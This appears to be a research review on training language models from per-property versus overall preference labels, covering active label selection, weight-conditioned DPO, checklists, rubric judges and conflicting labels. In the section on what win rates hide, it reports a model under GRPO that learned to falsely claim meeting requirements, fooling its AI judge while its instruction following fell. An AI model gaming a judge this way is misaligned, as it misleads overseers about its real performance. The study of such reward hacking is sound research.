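Developers can avoid the factor of $K$ by asking about only one property on each pair. With 1,200 labels and four properties, they can label 300 pairs on every property or 1,200 pairs on one property each. Both designs give 300 labels per property, but the second covers four times as many pairs. It also avoids paying for redundant labels when two properties, such as truthfulness and honesty, nearly always favor the same response.

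Using fewer labels doesn't necessarily save annotators' time. Suppose reading a pair takes 400 seconds and each judgement takes 10. Labelling 300 pairs on all four properties takes about 37 hours, while labelling 1,200 pairs on one property each takes about 137 hours. One property per pair makes more sense when responses are short, when different specialists judge different properties, or when the developer pays a fixed price per judgement.

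Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues note in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025) that preference data for different properties usually come in separate datasets, and that high-quality labels for several properties are laborious to collect.

With one label per pair, developers don't know how the two responses compare on the other $K-1$ properties, so they can't tell which pairs are conflicting. A weighted sum of DPO losses doesn't need this information, since each loss uses only its own property's labels. The corrected losses in DFPO and MODPO require it, so these methods use reward models to predict the missing gaps.

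Those predictions are more reliable if developers assign properties to pairs at random. If annotators judge harmlessness only on dangerous prompts and truthfulness only on factual ones, each reward model has to make predictions for a kind of prompt that was not in its training data.

### Choosing which property to ask about

Random assignment spends part of the budget on labels from which the model learns nothing new. Vu and colleagues treat each combination of a response pair and a property as a separate query and buy labels only for the most useful queries. Their method, OGC-DPO, estimates how far a label would move the language model and whether earlier labels have already moved it in that direction.

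1. The current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 pairs. With four properties, there are 12,000 possible queries.
2. For each pair, the method computes $q$, the probability that the first response wins according to the model's implicit rewards. It also computes the direction in which a label on that pair would change the model's parameters. It compresses this direction to 4,096 numbers and scales it to length 1, giving a vector $\phi$.
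3. For each property $k$, a small estimator predicts $p_k$, the probability that an annotator would prefer the first response on that property. The estimator is a language model trained with DPO on the labels bought so far for that property.
4. Each query gets the score $|q-p_k|\,\sqrt{\phi^\top V_k^{-1}\phi}$. The matrix $V_k$ records the directions that earlier labels for property $k$ have covered, so the second factor is smaller for a familiar direction.
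5. The method picks the query with the highest score, adds its direction to $V_k$ for that property alone, and repeats this until it has 300 queries.
6. The annotator answers the 300 queries. The answers update the estimators and train the language model, with one DPO loss per property and RACO's capped correction to combine the gradients.

Suppose the model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, and the estimators predict 20% for truthfulness and 70% for helpfulness. The gap $|q-p_k|$ is 0.5 for truthfulness and zero for helpfulness, so only the truthfulness label is worth collecting. If no earlier label has covered this direction, the truthfulness query scores 0.50. After the method selects it, another truthfulness query with the same gap and direction scores 0.45. The scores of helpfulness queries don't change, because each property has its own matrix.

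The rule measures the expected change to the model, not uncertainty about the answer. If both $q$ and $p_k$ are 50%, the query scores zero even though the label is unpredictable, because the two possible answers would change the model by equal amounts in opposite directions. The rule also favours conflicting pairs, since one model can't fit two opposite preferences. Excluding these pairs lowered the average reward in every setting.

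The estimators are untrained at the start, so the first round's 300 queries are chosen at random and divided equally among the properties. With five properties, each estimator begins with only 60 labels.

Vu and colleagues ran six rounds of labeling (1,800 labels in total) on three models and three sets of prompts, using reward models to simulate the labels. The table shows results for random selection, followed by OGC-DPO. The "worst" columns give the reward for the lowest-scoring property.

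| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF, average | PKU-SafeRLHF, worst | UltraFeedback, average | HelpSteer, average | HelpSteer, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 → 10.72 | 5.43 → 6.74 | 79.69 → 80.01 | 69.46 → 69.55 | 52.98 → 53.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 → 8.71 | 3.79 → 7.66 | 78.05 → 78.70 | 69.38 → 69.67 | 48.85 → 49.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 → 9.66 | 8.54 → 9.13 | 75.22 → 75.46 | 67.86 → 67.97 | 51.16 → 51.21 |

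On UltraFeedback, the worst-property reward also rose for every model, for example from 76.50 to 76.99 for Qwen. The gains are clear on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has two properties that often conflict, and small on the other datasets. Several of the small gains are no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same trained model. That variation doesn't include differences between training runs, which could be larger.

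The way Vu and colleagues simulated the labels may explain the small gains. They drew each label at random, and the better response won with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in raw reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, rewards often differ by several points, and a difference of 5 gives the better response a 99% chance of winning. For UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reported rewards appear to be the raw ones multiplied by 100. A reported lead of 10 points would then be a raw difference of 0.1, which gives the better response only a 52.5% chance. If so, many of these labels were close to coin flips, and careful selection couldn't have helped much.

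The same reward models also scored the trained models, so GPT-4o's comparisons with the starting model are a useful check. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama's win rate against the starting model was 76.4% with OGC-DPO and 66.5% with random selection, while Gemma's was 59.3% and 58.7%. On HelpSteer, random selection did slightly better than OGC-DPO for Gemma, with 63.3% against 62.6%.

These results don't show whether labelling one property per pair is better than labelling all of them, because the random baseline also labels one property per query. Two other selection methods, ActiveDPO and APO, use the same 300 labels on fewer pairs and label every property of each pair. The random baseline had a higher average reward than both for all three models on PKU-SafeRLHF, but not consistently elsewhere. ActiveDPO and APO also choose pairs differently, so the difference in reward could come from the labelling,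 the selection, or both. Vu and colleagues didn't include random selection of fully labelled pairs, which would have isolated the effect of labelling.

Their budget also assumes every judgement costs the same. They acknowledge that counting pairs would be more appropriate if an annotator could give all $K$ labels at once.

### Choosing pairs for overall comparisons

With overall labels, developers only have to choose which two responses to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) starts with responses from 30 models to each prompt. A reward model predicts each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a selection rule uses these predictions to pick two responses for a judge to label. The new labels then improve the reward model before the next batch.

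Two proposed selection rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, are designed to find pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible quality gap. DRTS uses the reward model's predictions to randomly sample a quality score for each response, then repeats the sampling. It pairs the highest-scoring response from the first draw with the lowest-scoring response from the second.

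The table shows how many percentage points DPO training on each dataset added to an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks, and how many points training on the same pairs added to a reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
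| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's rule. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. About half of DRTS's average gain for the language model came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

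The method in the last row needs no labels. It assumes that a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. This worked best for DPO but poorly for the reward model, and much worse with two other training methods. Selection rules meant to find the single best response also did badly, with gains of only about 2 points, because they tended to pair two strong responses.

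This experiment used score-based rankings, not direct choices. A language model scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5 on four properties, and the one with the higher mean became the preferred response, so each pair needed eight scores. At that rate, 10,000 selected pairs need 80,000 scores, while UltraFeedback's rule needs 960,000 for 60,000 prompts. Melikidze and colleagues did not do less scoring themselves, because they scored all the responses in advance to compare the rules.

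Large gaps helped here but not in Djuhera and colleagues' test on HelpSteer3, perhaps because their filter discarded most of the pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB keep every prompt and, for each one, choose a pair of responses that differ more clearly.

The benefit may depend on having a varied pool of responses. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues drew all candidates from the model in training, as Vu and colleagues did. They tested a rule that first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Across tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following, the rule did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, keep its general abilities during harmlessness training.

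Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so their result doesn't rule out the gains from OGC-DPO. All three studies used models as annotators, and none shows how many human labels active selection would save.

### Changing the weights later

If a developer later decides that truthfulness should count for more, they can recompute the aggregate scores from the stored property scores, rank the responses again and make new pairs without collecting new labels. Overall preference labels don't allow this, because an annotator who chose response A has already weighed its truthfulness against its helpfulness, and the label doesn't record how. If the new weights could reverse that choice, someone has to compare the responses again.

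Changing the weights in a weighted sum of DPO losses requires no new labels, because each label belongs to a named property. However, it doesn't have the same effect as reweighting scores. Suppose A scores 3 points higher than B on helpfulness and 1 point lower on truthfulness, and the weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for truthfulness. A's aggregate score is higher by $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$. The labels record only which response wins on each property, so the weighted loss favours B, which wins on truthfulness. A ranks above B when the helpfulness weight is above 0.25 with scores, or above 0.5 with labels.

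Adding a property always requires new labels. A developer with four responses to each prompt would need four more scores per prompt, or six more comparisons to cover every pair.

### One model for every set of weights

Even when the labels can be reused, a model trained for one set of weights has to be trained again for another. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured the training time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with two properties, harmlessness and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning for 11 sets of weights, in steps of 0.1, took 102 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per model. With four properties, the same steps give 286 sets of weights, and training a model for each would take about 2,650 GPU hours at the same rate.

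Giving the model the weights as an input, as COS-DPO does, can avoid these repeated runs. MO-ODPO, by Gupta and colleagues, draws a random set of weights at each training step and puts them at the start of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3". Users can later change the weights in the prompt. During training, the model writes two responses, and reward models score both on each property without seeing the weights. The response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the chosen one in an ordinary DPO step.

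MO-ODPO makes a new score-based ranking for every set of weights, but people only need to label enough pairs to train the reward models. Those labels can come from a separate dataset for each property.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with two small versions of PaLM 2 on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. MO-ODPO reached better combinations of the two properties than most of the other methods. The main exception, a method that trains a separate model for each property and averages their parameters, reached higher rewards on single properties but worse compromises between them.

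A poor choice of distribution for the random weights can leave parts of the Pareto front undertrained. Lee and colleagues found that mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same distribution produced a very narrow range of trade-offs, and drawing extreme weights more often widened the range.

MAESTRO adjusts the distribution of reward weights during training. It samples responses under different weights and draws more often from the weights under which the model does worst. To prevent a property with large reward values from dominating this adjustment, it rates each response on each property by roughly the share of the batch that the response beats. It trains the language model with PPO on the weighted sum of the original rewards.

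MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to produce one model for all weights, compared with 102 for the 11 separate models and about 20 for two other methods that train a single adjustable model. It matched or exceeded the separate models on the harmlessness and helpfulness task. It also stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training. They did not compare it with MO-ODPO.

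Putting weights in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will follow them closely. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that MO-ODPO's responses under different weights often earned similar rewards. They added a second loss that makes each response more likely under the weights that produced it than under another random set. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, this method raised the hypervolume, a measure of the region the Pareto front covers, from 1.54 to 2.70.

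The second loss may not account for all of that gain. Xie and colleagues describe their method without that loss as equivalent to MO-ODPO, but MO-ODPO computes one label from the weighted scores, while their method keeps a separate label for each property. The two can favour different responses when the labels for a pair conflict.

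## Which kind of label gives the better aligned model?

On the same data, training with averaged property scores usually gives a slightly better model than training with a single overall score. Labels on separate properties can do better still, but only if the labels rarely conflict and the loss corrects for the other properties. The best-controlled experiments use only labels computed from scores, so they don't show how good a model would be if annotators had chosen directly between two responses.

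### One overall score or an average of several

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on two versions of UltraFeedback with 60,908 pairs each. One version ranks responses by GPT-4's overall score and the other by the mean of its scores for four properties. The table shows results on 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

| Category | Starting model | Overall score | Averaged property scores |
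|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

Training on UltraFeedback mattered much more than the choice of label. Training with the overall score raised the average by 3.5 points, and using averaged property scores instead added another 0.7. Averaging did about 2 points better on each of reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, and slightly worse in the other three categories.

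GPT-4 gave the overall score to one response at a time, so that score is not an overall preference label. GPT-4 scored the properties with all four responses in view, so the averaged property scores may have done better because of this difference in scoring rather than because splitting quality into properties helps. Averaging four scores also cancels out some of the random error in each.

The two versions can also contain different response pairs for the same prompt, because each version's own scores determined its chosen response.

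Ivison and colleagues conclude that annotating each property and averaging the scores tends to work better than overall judgements. One of their reasons is that HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF (58.0 against 58.1) with 9,270 pairs instead of 158,530. The HelpSteer pairs came from average scores that excluded verbosity, while the HH-RLHF pairs came from people choosing directly between responses. But the two datasets also have different prompts and responses.

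They also trained on UltraFeedback responses from only the strongest, middling or weakest models, and got similar averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They take this as a sign that property annotations matter more than response quality. However, all three subsets used averaged property scores, so the result doesn't show which kind of annotation is better.

### Four ways to label the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by choosing the pairs before labelling them. For each prompt, they paired the response that had the highest mean score with another response chosen at random. This gave 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback and 18,010 from the HelpSteer datasets. They then trained on the same pairs in four ways.

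- **Overall scores:** The chosen response is the one with the better overall rating. HelpSteer has no separate overall score, so its helpfulness score probably served as one.
- **Averaged scores:** The chosen response has the higher mean over all properties.
- **Pooled labels:** Each pair gets one randomly drawn property, and the chosen response has the higher score on that property. Ordinary DPO then trains on all the pairs together.
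- **Corrected loss:** The labels are the same as the pooled ones, but the loss takes the predicted gaps on the other properties into account. Zhang and colleagues call this method DFPO in their text and DMPO in their tables.

Averaging would favor the longer of the two answers about vitamin D, but the pooled label would favor the shorter one if the property drawn were truthfulness.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares each response with one from GPT-4. The table shows the win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

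| Labels | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.00% | 8.25% | 9.12% | 9.12% |
| Overall scores | 19.96% | 9.95% | 16.47% | 11.71% |
| Averaged scores | 22.21% | 9.55% | 15.74% | 12.19% |
| Pooled labels | 21.14% | 9.97% | 15.60% | 10.63% |
| Corrected loss | 24.73% | 10.35% | 18.42% | 12.26% |

The corrected loss had the highest win rate in every column, with a mean of 16.4% over the four. The other three methods are hard to rank because their means are close (14.9% for averaged scores, 14.5% for overall scores and 14.3% for pooled labels) and their order changes from column to column. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so win rates in this range have standard errors of roughly 1 to 1.5 points, and most of the differences on HelpSteer are smaller than that.

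Averaged scores had a clearer advantage in a second test. Qwen2-Max, another language model, compared each trained model with the one trained on overall scores, using 1,030 prompts from five test sets. The win score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1.00 means equal shares of wins and losses.

| Labels | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer |
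|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Pooled labels | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Corrected loss | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.08 |

This test corrects less for length, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Length may explain why the two tests disagree about Qwen on UltraFeedback. Training Qwen on averaged scores gave a higher plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than training it on overall scores (9.73% against 8.11%), but a lower one after the length correction, probably because the model trained on averaged scores wrote longer answers.

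In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, averaging used eight scores for each UltraFeedback pair, four per response, while the pooled labels and the corrected loss used one label per pair. Pooling came fairly close to averaging while using much less of the annotation.

But a developer who collected only one label per pair could not have built these pairs, because finding the response with the highest mean score requires the scores for every property. The design may also favour averaging, because the averaged label always marks the best-scoring of the available responses as chosen, except in ties, while an overall or pooled label sometimes marks it as rejected. Drawing both responses at random would have avoided this problem.

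The advantage of the corrected loss may not come entirely from handling several properties. The method uses reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to resist the bias towards long answers, and ordinary DPO did not use them. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the corrected loss also won the comparisons judged by Qwen2-Max. Another possible reason is that the loss multiplies the gap in implicit reward by the number of properties. With four properties, this works like a $\beta$ four times as large, and DPO is sensitive to $\beta$. Running ordinary DPO with the larger $\beta$ would show how much this matters.

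Training the reward models and computing the correction also take time. For Llama, the corrected loss took 42.1 GPU hours on UltraFeedback and 13.7 on HelpSteer, compared with 33.6 and 10.0 for each of the other methods.

### When more labels conflict

The UltraFeedback results above come from a dataset in which about 10% of labels conflict with the overall preference. Zhang and colleagues made two more versions, with 20% and 30% conflict, by changing how often they drew each property. Overall and averaged scores don't depend on the drawn property, so the results for these scores stay the same. The table shows Llama's win scores against the model trained on overall scores.

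| Labels | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averaged scores | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Pooled labels | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Corrected loss | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

On AlpacaEval 2, raising conflict from 10% to 30% lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.14% to 16.44% for pooled labels and from 24.73% to 20.99% for the corrected loss. At 30% conflict, averaged scores therefore did best, at 22.21%, and pooled labels did worse than overall scores, which reached 19.96%.

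The corrected loss's win score fell by 0.16, slightly more than the 0.12 for pooled labels, though on AlpacaEval 2 it fell by less. In theory, the corrected loss should hold up better, because it is designed to optimize the average reward regardless of which property each label is about. Errors in the reward models may be part of the reason it didn't, and so may the cap on each predicted gap, which can leave the gap too small to offset a strong preference on the labelled property.

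The experiment changes the balance of properties as well as the amount of conflict. Zhang and colleagues produced more conflicting labels by more often drawing a property that tends to disagree with the overall preference. This gives that property more weight in the pooled data, whereas averaging still weights all four properties equally. Some of the damage may therefore come from the changed balance, which a developer could avoid by giving each property the same number of labels.

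### Criteria written for each prompt

Properties such as helpfulness and truthfulness apply to almost any prompt, but they can leave out requirements specific to a prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which uses new criteria for each prompt. Despite its name, the method trains with DPO on score-based rankings.

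1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads responses of varying quality to a prompt and lists the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no requirements. It gives each requirement an importance from 0 to 100.
2. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses.
3. The larger model scores each response from 0 to 100 on each requirement. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the mean. If a program can check the requirement, such as whether the text contains three commas, the program's verdict counts for half of the score.
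4. The response with the higher importance-weighted mean becomes the chosen one. DPO trains only on the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single requirement.

In early experiments, some models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material, and use a suitable tone.

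They compared RLCF with two simpler ways to use the same 72-billion-parameter judge. In one, the judge gave a single overall score from 0 to 100, also averaged over 25 attempts. In the other, it scored UltraFeedback's four properties from 1 to 5, and they averaged the four scores. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test how well a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare the overall quality of responses.

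| Labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| One overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Mean of four property scores | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Checklist scores | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The Arena-Hard figures are corrected for style and the AlpacaEval figures for length. The FollowBench figures are the average share of requirements that a model meets. FollowBench also measures how often a model meets all of them at once, but the published figures for that measure are identical for the two simpler methods at three of the five difficulty levels, which looks like a copying error.

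The two middle rows repeat the comparison between overall and averaged scores, this time with the same judge. Averaging the scores for four properties did better by 3.5 to 5.3 points on three benchmarks and worse by less than a point on the other two. Random error in the overall scores is unlikely to explain this, because each was the mean of 25 attempts on a fine scale. However, the researchers used a slightly different learning rate for the four-property version because it made that version a little stronger.

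Checklists were the only kind of label that improved the model on all five benchmarks. They beat the four fixed properties by about 4 points on each instruction-following test but by only 0.5 on Arena-Hard, and they trailed by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval. Skywork, a reward model that gives each response one overall score, did better than checklists on both tests of overall quality, with 50.3 on Arena-Hard and 41.5 on AlpacaEval, but it lowered the FollowBench result to 79.4.

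An overall score can fail to separate a good response from a bad one. A user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. When the judge scored the same responses against a checklist that required an accurate and complete translation in Spanish, the correct translation got 95.2 and the jumble got 0.

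The benefit depends on good criteria. When the larger model wrote checklists from the prompt alone, the trained model scored 82.5 on FollowBench, no better than before training. Scoring is also slow, taking about four days on eight H100 processors. Scoring each requirement five times instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

### Scores and comparisons with written criteria

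A judge can also use written criteria to compare two responses directly. *OpenRubrics*, a 2025 paper on rubrics for reward modelling, presents Rubric-RM, a model that writes criteria for a prompt and then uses them to choose the better of two responses. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, compare Rubric-RM with ReVeR, which scores each response separately.

ReVeR divides the criteria into hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, and principles, which it scores from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its mean score on the principles is $\bar{p}$, its aggregate score is

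$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

Each rule that a response meets adds 1 to its score, while all the principles together add less than 1. A response that meets three rules and scores 80 and 60 on two principles gets 3.69, while one that meets only two rules but scores 100 on both principles gets 2.99. Good style therefore can't make up for a broken rule, as it could with a plain mean.

Liu and Wang had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write eight responses to each prompt, and each judge picked the best and the worst for DPO. Rubric-ARM, like Rubric-RM, compares responses in pairs. The average in the last column also includes IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark.

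| Judge | IFEval, all requirements met | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.1 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM (comparisons) | 72.6 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM (comparisons) | 73.9 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| ReVeR (scores) | 77.1 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 57.9 |

Here, scores did better than direct comparisons by an AI judge. But ReVeR can also run short programs to check a response, while the other two judges can only read it. In one case, a user asked for advice on choosing a college and required the letter p to appear at least 15 times in the response. ReVeR counted the letters and preferred the response with 16 in all six attempts, while Rubric-ARM preferred the one with 13 in all six. ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM was 3 to 4 points on IFEval and MulDimIF, which test whether a model meets explicit requirements, but only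 1.4 points on Arena-Hard. Counting may therefore explain much of the difference. The judges also used different criteria and picked different pairs.

Other researchers use many criteria to decide which pairs are good enough to train on. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) builds pairs for models that handle images as well as text. A chosen response must get full credit on most of the essential criteria, with partial credit on at most one, and a rejected response must have definite flaws. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that this filtering substantially improved benchmark results, whereas filtering by outcomes alone lowered them below the baseline.

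Some developers still use single overall scores. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese language model, had gpt-oss-120b give each response in most of their DPO data one helpfulness score from 1 to 10. The score covered correctness, depth, creativity and other qualities. They used a separate judge prompt for safety and dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

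### What an overall win rate can hide

A model can win more comparisons while getting worse at following instructions. Liu and Wang also trained models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. With Rubric-ARM as the judge, the model's uncorrected Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, the highest in the experiment. But the share of IFEval prompts where it met every requirement fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, and its MulDimIF score fell from 51.7 to 39.3.

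The model had learned to claim success, explicitly stating that it had met the requirements in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, compared with one for the starting model. Such a claim can mislead a judge that reads only the response. Correcting for style reduced the gain on Arena-Hard to 2.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues may have missed a similar trade-off, because they trained on labels for honesty and truthfulness but measured only overall quality. Qwen2-Max, for example, gave each response a single score for its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so a model that became more helpful and less honest could still have won more often. AlpacaEval 2 may also partly reward a model for learning to write responses that GPT-4 would score highly, because GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback and its successor, GPT-4o, judged AlpacaEval 2.

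Vári-Kakas and colleagues did measure each property separately. On every property except honesty, Gemma did slightly better when trained with equally weighted per-property losses than with DPO on summed scores. This experiment also used simulated labels and an AI judge.

Checklists are particularly weak on safety. They picked the better response in 71.4% of RewardBench's safety examples, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* warns that RLCF is no substitute for safety training. RLCF's good results are evidence that a model follows instructions better, but they don't show that it is safer.

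Label accuracy is also a poor guide to the trained model's quality. Skywork was more accurate than checklists on RewardBench in hard chat, safety and reasoning, yet the model trained with it was worse at following detailed instructions. Liu and Wang raised ReVeR's average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% with further training, but the average score of the resulting DPO model fell from 57.9 to 57.4.

*CriterAlign* (2026) found that AI judges were better at predicting which of two pieces of code people prefer when they compared the two than when they scored each one separately. Scoring each response on several criteria and adding up the scores matched people's choices in 47.5% of cases, or 49.6% with weighted criteria. A single overall comparison matched about 60%, and comparing the responses on each criterion matched 61.8%. But nobody trained a language model on these labels, so it isn't clear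 that comparisons would also produce a better aligned model.

Simulated labels also can't test the main practical arguments for each approach. Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators judge one property more easily and consistently than overall quality. A label computed from an existing score doesn't gain that consistency, and it can't capture a small difference that an annotator would notice only by comparing two responses directly.

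Zhang and colleagues collected per-property labels for one experiment, on sales scripts for Taobao Live, a live-shopping service. Qwen-Max 2.5 labelled 30,000 pairs, each on one of four properties: truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness or linguistic style. DPO on the pooled labels gave a win score of 1.33 against the starting model. They didn't train a model on overall choices or averaged scores for the same scripts, so the result shows only that pooled per-property labels can work.

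## Should pairs on which the properties disagree be averaged, dropped or kept?

The evidence on dropping such pairs is divided. Models trained with ordinary DPO improved when researchers dropped most of the pairs with weak or no agreement between properties, but excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward with a training method that keeps the properties separate.

For the two answers about vitamin D, averaging the four scores gives a single label in favour of the longer answer. If the developer drops the pair, the model learns nothing from it. If the developer keeps the pair, the model trains on a separate label for each property. The labels for instruction following and helpfulness favour the longer answer, while those for truthfulness and honesty favour the shorter one.

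### What averaging and voting do to a disagreement

A mean can hide a very low score. A response that scores 5 on three properties and 1 on truthfulness has a mean of 4.0, which beats the 3.75 of a response that scores 4 on the same three properties and 3 on truthfulness. DPO then trains the model to prefer the less truthful response. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem during training. When several properties share one reward, training mainly improves the easiest ones, which can make others, such as harmlessness or conciseness, worse.

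A developer could ignore the size of the scores and, in each pair, choose the response that wins on more properties. But with three or more responses, these choices can form a cycle. For example, if three properties rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three properties.

| Response | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
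| A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.67 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.33 |

Response A beats B on truthfulness and harmlessness, B beats C on truthfulness and helpfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each response loses one comparison on two of the three properties, so majority vote produces a cycle with no best response. If three properties ranked three responses independently and at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Real properties tend to agree more often than random rankings do, so cycles should be rarer.

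DPO can't learn a cycle, because it gives each response a single implicit reward. If it trains on all nine labels in the example, the loss is lowest when the three rewards are equal, so the labels cancel out. A developer who keeps one pair per prompt wouldn't notice the cycle, but B would be chosen if paired with C and rejected if paired with A.

Aggregate scores never form a cycle, because they put every response on a single scale. Here the order is B, A, C, but B ranks above A only because its three-point lead in helpfulness outweighs a one-point deficit on each of the other properties. A weighted sum assumes that a point on one property is always worth the same number of points on another. If helpfulness had less than a quarter of the total weight, A would rank above B.

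### Compromises that a weighted sum never picks

Some reasonable compromises can't rank first under a weighted average, whatever the weights. Suppose response A scores 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, B scores 2 and 10, and C scores 5 on both. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness $1-w$, the weighted averages are $2+8w$ for A, $10-8w$ for B and 5 for C. Either A or B always averages at least 6, so C never ranks first, although neither A nor B is better than C on both properties.

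The same can happen with whole models. If we plot each model's average helpfulness against its average harmlessness, maximising a weighted sum of the two is like moving a straight line in from the top right until it touches a model. The weights set the line's slope. If the Pareto front bends inwards, the line touches a model on one side or the other of the bend before it reaches those inside.

As in MOPO's toy problem, a model that answered like A half the time and like B the other half would have higher average scores than one that always answered like C. A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable would still prefer C, and could favour it by ranking responses by their lowest score. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar goal, maximising the reward on the lowest-scoring property, but leave it to future work.

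Some methods change the weighting during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the reward according to how much the current model extends the Pareto front. A model that doesn't extend the front still gets a minimum factor of 0.5, because a reward of zero led to longer and less accurate responses.

### Keeping only the pairs with the most agreement

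Zhang and colleagues argue for dropping pairs on which the properties disagree. They found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples, yet only about 10% of the labels in their main training set conflict with the overall preference. This is probably because each training pair has a label for only one randomly drawn property. If one of the four properties disagrees with the rest, the draw picks it only a quarter of the time.

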